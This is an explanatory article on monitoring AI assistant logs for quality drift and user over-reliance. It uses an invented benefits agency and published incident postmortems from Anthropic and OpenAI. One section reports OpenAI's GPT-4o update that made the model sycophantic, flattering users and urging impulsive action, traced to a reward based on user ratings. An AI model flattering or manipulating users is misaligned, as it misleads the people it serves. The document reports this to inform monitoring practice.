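# Monitoring AI assistant logs for drift and user bias before incidents happen

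## What the logs of an AI assistant show, and what drift and user bias are

An AI assistant is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that answers questions, drafts text or acts for a user. The developer builds the model or the product, and the deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or a government office, puts it to use. Each interaction can leave a log, which records the input, the output, the version of the system and what the user did next. Many deployers open their logs only after a complaint or an accident. They can also check them on a schedule for a decline in the quality of the answers (drift) and for distortions in how people use them (user bias).

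All sections use the same invented example. A benefits agency has an assistant that drafts 20,000 decisions a week for 400 caseworkers, about 50 drafts each. At the start, 4% of the drafts, or 800 a week, contain a material error, meaning one that would change a decision or mislead the user if nobody corrected it. After drift, the rate is 6%, or 1,200 a week. Each caseworker goes from two bad drafts a week to three on average, but even at the old rate a caseworker would get three or more by chance in about one week out of three. So even a caseworker who caught every error would have little reason to think that something had changed in any given week. The 400 extra bad drafts become visible when someone adds up the records from all the caseworkers.

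### One decision, step by step

A caseworker opens a claim for housing support from a part-time worker with €12,000 in savings and asks the assistant for a draft. The log now holds the time, the identifiers of the caseworker and the claim, and the input, which consists of the request and the data from the claim form.

The caseworker doesn't see most of what happens next. The agency's software adds its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. It searches a store of regulations and attaches the passages it finds, a step called retrieval. It may also call a tool, in this case one that queries the tax authority's database of earnings. Then it sends everything to a vendor's model, with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The model returns a draft that recommends refusal because the savings exceed the limit of €10,000.

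OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a named field for nearly all of this. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for input messages, system instructions, retrieved documents with their relevance scores, the arguments and results of tool calls, the temperature, the output, and any evaluation score for the output. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers the single call to a model, has one field for the model that the software requested and another for the model that answered. It makes the text of prompts and answers opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. A deployer who never opts in therefore logs model names, settings and word counts, but not the text of prompts and answers.

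The caseworker then may or may not read the draft before signing, editing or rejecting it. Rejecting or changing what the assistant proposed is called an override. OpenTelemetry's list of fields doesn't include one for overrides, so the agency has to take the edits, the time between opening and signing, and the final decision from its own case-management system and join them to the log by claim number. The result of an appeal, months later, is recorded in yet another system. Without the join, the agency knows what the assistant proposed but not what people did with it. Even with the complete record, someone still has to grade the refusal to determine whether it was correct.

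### Input drift, performance drift and three kinds of data shift

Input drift is a change in what users ask or what data the assistant receives. Performance drift is a change in how often the assistant's output is right or good enough. Input drift can be harmless, and performance can drift while the inputs look the same as before, so an agency that measures only one can miss the other.

Statisticians distinguish covariate shift, label shift and concept drift (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*). Let X be the input (the claim with its documents) and Y the correct answer (the decision a faultless caseworker would reach). P(X) is then the mix of incoming claims, and P(Y|X) is the relation between a claim and its correct decision.

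In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the agency's assistant makes a material error in 3% of claims from employees and 13% of claims from the self-employed. When 10% of claims come from the self-employed, the overall error rate is 4%. Then a factory closes, many of its workers become self-employed, and the self-employed share of claims rises to 30%. The overall error rate rises to 6%, although the assistant is no worse at either type of claim and the right decision on any given claim has not changed.

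Label shift is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the correct answers, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the clinical example of influenza, which more patients have in winter. At the agency, a hard winter might raise the share of sickness claimants who are unfit for work. The files of fit and unfit claimants would each look as they did in summer, but an assistant tuned to the summer proportions would refuse too many borderline claims.

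Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Suppose parliament raises the savings limit from €10,000 to €16,000 in April. A part-time worker with €12,000 who was correctly refused in March should no longer be refused, even if she submits the same form with the same figures.

Concept drift is the hardest kind of drift to detect through monitoring. A change in the mix of claims shows up in the inputs. A change in the mix of correct answers usually does too, because it brings a different mix of files. In pure concept drift, the inputs stay the same while the correct answers change, so the agency will find it only by checking answers against the current rules.

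Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that researchers who work on data streams commonly use "concept drift" for any change, whereas a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues used "dataset shift" as the general term. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) counts every change in P(X) as covariate drift and adds the word "pure" when P(Y|X) stays the same, so one event can fit several terms. That looser usage suits practice better. The new savings limit, for example, changes the right answers and also attracts people who would not have bothered to apply before.

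Dolin and colleagues cover only predictive models, not language models. Their categories apply well to a decision to grant or refuse, but less well to the letter explaining it, since many different letters would be acceptable. More importantly, all three categories describe changes in the world around a fixed model, whereas an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers may itself change.

### Why an assistant changes though nobody retrained it

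The model is one part of an assistant among several, and the other parts change more often. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalating requests in language-model systems, names models, search indexes, tools and policies as things that change repeatedly. At the agency the causes might look like this:

| What changes | Invented example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A manager adds "keep letters short" to the standing instructions, and the drafts start to omit the calculation | Text or version of the system instructions |
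| Retrieval source | Someone uploads the April regulations and leaves the March ones in the store | Identifiers of the retrieved documents |
| Tool | The tax authority renames a column, and earnings come back empty | Results of the tool call |
| Routing | To save money, the software sends short claims to a smaller model | Name of the model that answered |
| Settings | An engineer lowers the maximum length, and long letters break off | Settings, and the reason the output stopped |
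| Vendor update | The vendor alters the model behind an unchanged name | Often none |
| Users | A second office joins, with more disability claims | User identifiers and input text |

Vendor updates are the hardest of these to detect. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe how vendors change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety policies or the systems that run it, while keeping the same network address. Vendors rarely publish version identifiers detailed enough to show these changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using fixed versions where vendors offer them, because a decline after an unannounced update can go undetected until users complain.

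A planned model upgrade can cause trouble too. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes moving a company's search application to newer models, quotes the prompting guide for GPT-4.1. According to the guide, prompts tuned for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less strongly. Suppose the agency's prompt never mentioned appeal rights, because the old model included them anyway. The new model may leave them out even though the prompt hasn't changed.

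Some apparent changes are due to chance. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several of Anthropic's Claude models, and found that the output for the same prompt could pass every check in one run and fail in the next. They also saw one function pass its tests one day and fail a test the next, which they took as a hint that the vendor had silently changed something. That is possible, but a single failure is weak evidence when results vary that much between runs.

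*RADE* measures drift between two consecutive versions as the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome, such as an answer from the old version and a referral to a human from the new one. The formula is D = Pr[g<sub>t</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>t+1</sub>(x)], where g<sub>t</sub>(x) is the outcome that version t gives to request x. A value above zero may reflect an improvement, so the measure is used to pick out requests that need inspection. It misses changes in content within one type of outcome. If the assistant rejects the part-time worker's claim before the update and grants it afterward, both responses count as answers and D does not change.

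### User bias

User bias is a systematic distortion in how people use the assistant, as distinct from bias in the model's output. Either can occur without the other. For example, people can use an assistant in a biased way even when its drafts treat all claimants alike.

Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms this way and connects over-reliance with automation bias, the older term from research on aviation and medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a formal definition of automation bias from that research, which covers two kinds of mistake. A caseworker who signs the April refusal makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation. A caseworker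 who overlooks a missing medical certificate because the draft did not mention it makes an error of omission.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and the experimenters had first built trust in it with ten correct suggestions, so the figures can't be used to predict how often staff in a benefits office would err. Still, the drop among very experienced readers makes it hard to assume that experienced staff will catch the errors.

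Under-reliance means using the assistant too little. For example, a caseworker who once had to apologise for a bad draft now writes every disability decision from scratch, including the great majority that the assistant had drafted correctly. The agency loses the time those drafts would have saved, and its decisions contain the caseworker's mistakes instead of the assistant's.

Both habits are hard to see in the logs. If 4% of drafts contain errors, a caseworker who signs all 50 of a week's drafts unread leaves 50 acceptances, while a colleague who reads every draft and catches every error leaves an average of 48 acceptances and two overrides. A count of acceptances also does not separate people who relied on the AI from people who had reached the same view themselves, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes.

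Unequal treatment of groups means that users handle the assistant's output differently depending on whom it concerns. For example, caseworkers might sign a drafted refusal immediately when the claimant has a foreign name but check it again when the name is familiar. The drafts could be equally good for both groups, but wrong refusals would still go uncorrected more often for claimants with foreign names.

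One-sided questioning means phrasing a request to favour the answer the user already expects. "List the grounds for refusing this claim" will produce a different draft from "Is this claimant eligible?" In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people to write search terms on six topics. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way, and the direction correlated modestly with the person's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). Few people seem to do this on purpose. In a companion study of 713 people, 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* describes how users can keep refining the AI's replies until they get the account they prefer, so a conversation offers more room for one-sided questioning than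 a search box.

User bias and model bias can reinforce each other. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the classifier's answers went from choosing "more sad" 50% of the time to 56% in their own first judgements. Much of the amplification came from noise in the training answers. When the researchers put the same 3-point bias into otherwise accurate labels, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. Judging faces is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the same feedback can happen at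 the agency. If it uses past decisions as examples for the assistant, every wrong refusal that a caseworker signed unread becomes an example for later drafts. Caseworkers' decisions on borderline claims are also noisy, which could amplify any bias in them.

### Two ways into the same records

Post-incident review starts after a harm, a failure or a complaint is known. Proactive monitoring means measuring the logs on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. It is part of post-deployment monitoring, a field whose common terminology is nascent, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. Post-incident review and proactive monitoring use the same logs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, notes that records of model calls and tool calls serve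 audits and post-incident analysis and also supply the feedback for improving the system.

If the part-time worker appeals, a reviewer pulls the log of that claim, finds the March regulations among the retrieved documents, and traces them back to the day someone uploaded the new set without deleting the old one. The review explains one refusal but doesn't show how many others there were. A monitoring team starts with a random sample of drafts instead of a single case. It draws a new sample every week, has it graded, and compares the error rate with the baseline, which is the level of quality or behaviour measured earlier, here 4%. This estimates the error rate for all 20,000 drafts but doesn't at first explain the errors.

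The graders may be people or a model judge, which is a language model that grades logged outputs in place of a human reviewer. The team can also repeatedly send the live assistant a fixed set of test inputs, called a probe set. Because these inputs stay the same, a lasting change in the answers points to a change in the assistant rather than in the claimants.

Scheduled checks also produce false alarms, which are alerts that go off when nothing that matters has changed. If the agency grades 200 drafts a week and the true error rate is still 4%, it should expect eight errors a week. But in about one week out of nine, it will find twelve or more by chance, an apparent error rate of 6% or higher.

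## What waiting for incidents catches and what it misses

Scheduled checks take staff time and sometimes raise false alarms, so a deployer might reasonably prefer to investigate complaints as they arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of declines in quality that they discovered more or less this way. Waiting should work at least as well for them as for anyone, because they have millions of users, many of them programmers who can describe a fault precisely, and engineers who can drop other work to look for the cause.

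### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

On 5 August, 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A day later, a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August,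 the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests. A conversation sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

At first Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. That is understandable, because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, as the software developer Willison remarked at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. By late August the reports were so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and undid the other two changes between 2 and 12 September.

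Anthropic usually checks its systems with benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try them, and releases changes to small groups first. None of this caught the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

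Another reason may be that, in the first weeks, the fault would have lowered test scores too little to distinguish from chance variation, even if the test requests had gone through the same faulty routing as everyone else's. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong place and every one of them fails, the average score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 tasks of which the model normally passes 80%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points.

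Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for stray characters. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and building better tools for investigating user feedback.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

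| Change | In force | What went wrong | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | Tests had shown slightly lower quality, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasons for its earlier edits | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions |
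| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Weeks of testing with the usual evaluations showed no decline |

Users again reported the problem. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problem in its evaluations or through its own staff's use of the tool. Engineers who were already investigating found the length limit only by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction. It credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

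Afterwards, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It now intends to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality.

The company also lost goodwill because of the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied users were largely to blame, and that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs a security company, welcomed the explanation but called the month it took "crummy".

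### An update that users liked

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why checks before release didn't stop the update.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions and an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Both gave good results, and OpenAI relied on them even though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. One likely cause of the problem was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other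 changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

The company began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. Its staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they had seen enough to act. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with 30 for Anthropic's routing error. It probably helped that the change had reached all users within two days, staff were already watching for its effects, and the previous version was ready to restore.

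OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is the testers' impression, and to announce small updates too.

Later incidents have also often come to light through user reports. In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status timeline, shows that the company applied a first remedy about eight hours after opening the investigation and declared the incident resolved a day after that. The timeline doesn't give the cause or the time the fault began. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, doesn't give a cause either.

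### Why the companies' own tests came second

Both companies were already testing their products, but users noticed the faults first. This weakens the argument that more measurement would have prevented the trouble.

The tests missed problems partly because they often ran on something other than what customers were using. Many of Anthropic's staff, for example, had a different build of Claude Code. In other cases the tests showed signs of a problem and the company decided to go ahead anyway. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts all three Claude Code changes as failures of internal testing, but by Anthropic's own account it knew that lower effort meant slightly worse answers. OpenAI's testers had also raised doubts. More monitoring wouldn't have helped in either case unless someone had been willing to act on the results.

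Published postmortems are also a biased sample. If an automatic check catches a fault within ten minutes, users never notice and the company has nothing to explain in public. A company's full incident records give a fairer count. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's. Between June 2020 and February 2024, people such as customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors therefore found more than 60% of incidents even in the AI services.

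Those monitors mostly track what cloud services have always tracked, such as failed calls and slow responses. Chen and colleagues note that when the model's output is at fault, users often have to report the incident. The monitors for AI services also gave more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the data end in early 2024, so today's figures may well be better.

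None of these accounts describes a team that grades a random sample of real answers every week, as the benefits agency is considering, so they don't show whether such a team would have found the problems sooner. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error, it almost certainly would not have, because only one or two of 200 sampled Sonnet 4 requests would have gone to the wrong server.

A customer's search of its own logs comes closer to a test. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of Claude Code before Anthropic's explanation appeared. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. One finding was that the average number of times the tool read code before editing it had fallen from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, citing The Register. A program can compute that average every night without anyone grading an answer.

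Laurenzo's team checked the logs because it had already noticed a decline, as she explains in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, so this was not proactive monitoring. Still, one customer's records contained a strong signal, though they were less useful for finding the cause. Her analysis pointed to shallower reasoning, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny on Hacker News, replied that a February change had only hidden the reasoning from the screen. Laurenzo also dated the decline to February, before the first of the changes that Anthropic later admitted.

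### The arithmetic of complaints

At the invented benefits agency, drift raises the number of bad drafts from 800 to 1,200 a week. If caseworkers and claimants together report 1% of these, reports rise from 8 to 12 a week. The 1% is an assumption, and an agency that waits for complaints cannot check it.

No one could conclude much from that. If reports arrive independently, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here √8 ≈ 2.8. As with the graded sample of 200 drafts, the agency would get 12 or more by chance in about one week out of nine without any drift. With the drift, it would still get 8 or fewer in about one week out of six. Real complaint counts vary more than this, because a newspaper story or a keen adviser at a charity can prompt many complaints at once.

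Suppose the agency investigates whenever it receives 15 or more reports in a week. Without drift, this happens about once a year. After the drift, the chance is 23% in any given week, so the agency waits a little over four weeks on average, while the assistant produces about 1,750 extra bad drafts. Quarterly totals would show the change clearly, with 156 reports instead of 104 and a standard deviation of about 10, but by then the assistant would have produced 5,200 extra bad drafts.

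A steady 1% reporting rate is statistically as good as that sample, which is also 1% of the week's drafts. But the agency can enlarge the sample whenever it likes and always knows how large it is, whereas it can't make people report more errors and doesn't notice when the reporting rate falls. If caseworkers lose patience with the reporting form and the rate slips from 1% to 0.67% while errors rise by half, the agency still gets eight reports a week.

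Underreporting is a familiar problem in medicine. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a system that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. They expect adverse event reports to be an insufficient safeguard, because people typically report few of the problems they have with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists also read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

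An agency also can't count on learning from incidents elsewhere. At the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, one participant complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage. The news is unlikely to cover a slightly higher rate of wrongly refused housing claims. Other participants said they lacked guidance on how to report an incident.

### Over-reliance produces almost no reports

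A caseworker reports a bad draft only after recognising it as bad. A caseworker who accepts a wrong refusal believes it is right and has nothing to report. Over-reliance therefore reduces complaints while increasing the harm.

Suppose caseworkers at the invented agency catch half of the 800 bad drafts each week and report 2% of the ones they catch, which gives eight reports a week. Then bad drafts rise to 1,200 a week, and the caseworkers, who have become used to signing, catch only a third. They still catch 400 and file eight reports, but the number of wrong decisions that leave the office has doubled from 400 to 800 a week.

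Claimants can complain too, but they do so late and mostly about errors that hurt them. Someone wrongly refused may appeal, but the result arrives months later, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to write in. Some errors also make complaints less likely. For example, if a new model leaves appeal rights out of the letters, fewer people will know they can appeal.

User ratings don't reliably catch what incident reports miss, and they can be misleading, as they were in OpenAI's A/B test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations with Claude might lead people to false beliefs or to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million consumer conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up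 more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and consumers who ask for advice about relationships differ from caseworkers with a queue of claims. But the same mechanism can easily apply to caseworkers, because a confident draft that saves them twenty minutes feels like good service whether or not it is correct.

Drops in quality are even harder to notice when steps are fully automated. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who observed that a programmer working directly with the assistant sees a drop in quality and can correct course, whereas in an automated pipeline the drop shows up only several tasks later. At the agency, the equivalent would be a drafted decision that goes straight into the payment system.

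### In favour of incident review

Incident review is much better than routine measurement at finding causes. In December 2024, for example, Anthropic's engineers worked around a problem that sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. The fault came and went depending on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers could have detected a problem from a weekly error rate, but tracing it to the compiler required days of investigation.

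Reviews also catch things that nobody thought to measure. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked them to check those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

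This didn't seem alarming, but a few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. When staff broke down the live traffic, they found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They traced the habit to a training reward that had favoured creature metaphors. No sensible monitoring plan would have included a count of goblin mentions, but once somebody asked about them, staff could quickly find the answer in the logs.

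Such discoveries often lead to scheduled checks. OpenAI's sycophancy tests and Anthropic's test for stray characters both resulted from reviews, and an agency that found the March regulations among its retrieved documents would presumably start checking for outdated documents.

Incident review takes very little work until something goes wrong. The agency has to keep its logs and know who would investigate. After an incident, the work comes all at once. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI responded in October 2025 to weeks of complaints about Codex, its coding assistant. The company had a group of engineers investigate full time for a week, although neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a decline. The engineers re-examined over 100 code changes, and with better reporting tools the company began sorting through more than 100 user reports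 a day.

OpenAI found several problems in Codex rather than a single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, answers got worse when the software had summarised a long conversation several times, and a bug that affected under 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI then set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

Incident reviews don't always find the cause. Engineers under pressure often want to stop the damage first, and returning to the previous version may do that without showing what went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents in the Microsoft records, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes.

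Even a thorough search can miss a fault. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new security step that ran at start-up. The October investigators tested every version from that period and saw no regression. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the security step had introduced one. He reported it on 8 January 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it. A fix followed the next day, 100 days after the release.

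## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

An organisation can rarely recover information it didn't log at the time. If the agency's software doesn't store which regulations it attached to a draft in April, nobody can reconstruct that in December. But if the agency kept everything indefinitely and let anyone read it, it would hold an open file on every claimant's health and money and a minute-by-minute record of how 400 employees work. It therefore has to choose which fields to log, how long to keep them and who may read them, preferably before the assistant goes live.

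### The record of one draft

The agency should have the record below for the part-time worker with €12,000 in savings, whose claim the assistant wrongly proposed to refuse in April. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number, draft number, time | Claim 48213, draft 1, 14 April, 10:42 | Joining the draft to the decision; dating a change |
| Input | Request for a draft; part-time job, €12,000 in savings | Measuring input drift; grading, because a grader needs the facts |
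| Retrieved documents and tool results | March regulations; earnings of €900 a month | Telling a retrieval or tool fault from a fault in the model |
| Output | Refusal, savings above €10,000 | Measuring the error rate |
| Versions | Model name returned by the vendor, prompt 31, document store of 2 April, settings | Comparing quality before and after a change |
| User role | Housing caseworker, second year, code C118 | Comparing reliance between roles; seeing whether a problem is widespread |
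| Time to decision | 40 seconds | Spotting drafts that people may have signed unread |
| Edits | None | Finding corrections that nobody reported |
| Override and reason | No override | Measuring under-reliance; separating wrong drafts from matters of style |
| Later outcome | Appeal allowed, 11 December | Knowing whether accepted drafts were right |

The versions and the later outcome matter most, because the other fields are hard to interpret without them. Suppose the error rate has risen from 4% to 6% because the software now sends 40% of the drafts to a smaller model, which makes a material error in 9% of them. The rate for the other drafts is still 4%. In four weeks the agency grades 800 drafts and can expect 48 errors. With a version stamp on each draft, it would see about 29 errors among the 320 from the smaller model and 19 among the other 480. Without the stamp, it would know only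 that quality fell, and it might rewrite a prompt that was fine. Even with the stamp, the agency has to compare similar claims. If the smaller model gets only short claims, the agency should compare its error rate with the rate for short claims before the change.

A single version number for the whole assistant is too coarse, since the prompt, the documents and the model change on different days. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether the logs record each call to an outside component, along with the component's version, so that someone can later reconstruct how it contributed to the output. If a vendor changes a model without changing its name, the date of the call may be the only clue in the log to which version ran.

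The link to the outcome is just as important for judging the caseworkers, because the number of overrides doesn't show how many were correct. Suppose they override 800 drafts in a week when 1,200 are bad. They may have caught 800 bad drafts and missed 400, or caught 400, missed 800 and rejected 400 good ones.

Appeals alone can't show which decisions were correct, so the outcome field should also hold reviewers' grades for a random sample of decisions. The field also needs a value for "not yet known". If the software counts an empty field as a correct decision, the most recent weeks will always look best.

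The field for reasons can itself make caseworkers more likely to accept drafts if they have to type an explanation to override one but can accept it with a click. Choosing from a short list of reasons takes less work than typing, and the agency could also ask for a reason after a few randomly chosen acceptances.

Many logging systems record only technical details. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and versions are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. It proposes also recording where a person was supposed to check the work, any repairs, and who owned the final decision. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an invented hiring process and one court case about an airline's chatbot, which are weak evidence that the extra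 fields improve monitoring.

### Records in several systems

The agency has to match its log entries to the case-management system and the appeal records, and the entries that fail to match are unlikely to be a random sample.

Suppose caseworkers reject 1,000 of 20,000 drafts in a week. For 300 of those, they close the draft and write the decision on a blank form, which has no draft number. The agency then finds 700 overrides among 19,700 matched drafts, a rate of 3.6% instead of 5%. The missing 300 may well include the worst drafts, since caseworkers would rather replace those than edit them. To prevent this, the software can create one identifier when the caseworker opens the claim and pass it to every other system and to the blank form. The monitoring team should also check every week how many drafts have no matching decision.

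The problem grows when several AI agents share the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log captures the complete decision, because each agent holds part of the evidence. It suggests a common protocol for tracing decisions across agents but leaves the formal specification to future work. The employer may also have no record of some AI use. Rao and colleagues describe employees who have an authorised AI tool but still put some questions to AI services through personal accounts.

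A company can also have records it can't use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A simple test is to ask a colleague to assemble the full record of a decision made five months ago.

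### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the invented assistant would probably count as high-risk. A provider, the Act's term for a developer, can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only preparatory work, but that would be hard to maintain for an assistant that recommends refusals. "Provider" also covers an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so an agency that combines a vendor's model with its own prompts and documents may be both provider and deployer.

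The European Commission's *Article 12*, the rule on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. These fields are sensible, but Article 12 doesn't list them. *ComplianceAtlas* also counts logging only a sample as a defect, so an agency that grades 200 drafts a week should still log all 20,000. A European standard could eventually settle which fields to log. *Causal Attribution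 for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that a draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions for use. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If they have reason to believe that the system presents a risk as the AI Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use.

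These rules still allow weak monitoring. If the instructions for use barely cover quality, the deployer has little to monitor. A six-month retention period is also too short for the hypothetical agency, which received the appeal result after eight months. If the agency deletes the draft in October, it learns in December that the refusal was wrong but can no longer find out why.

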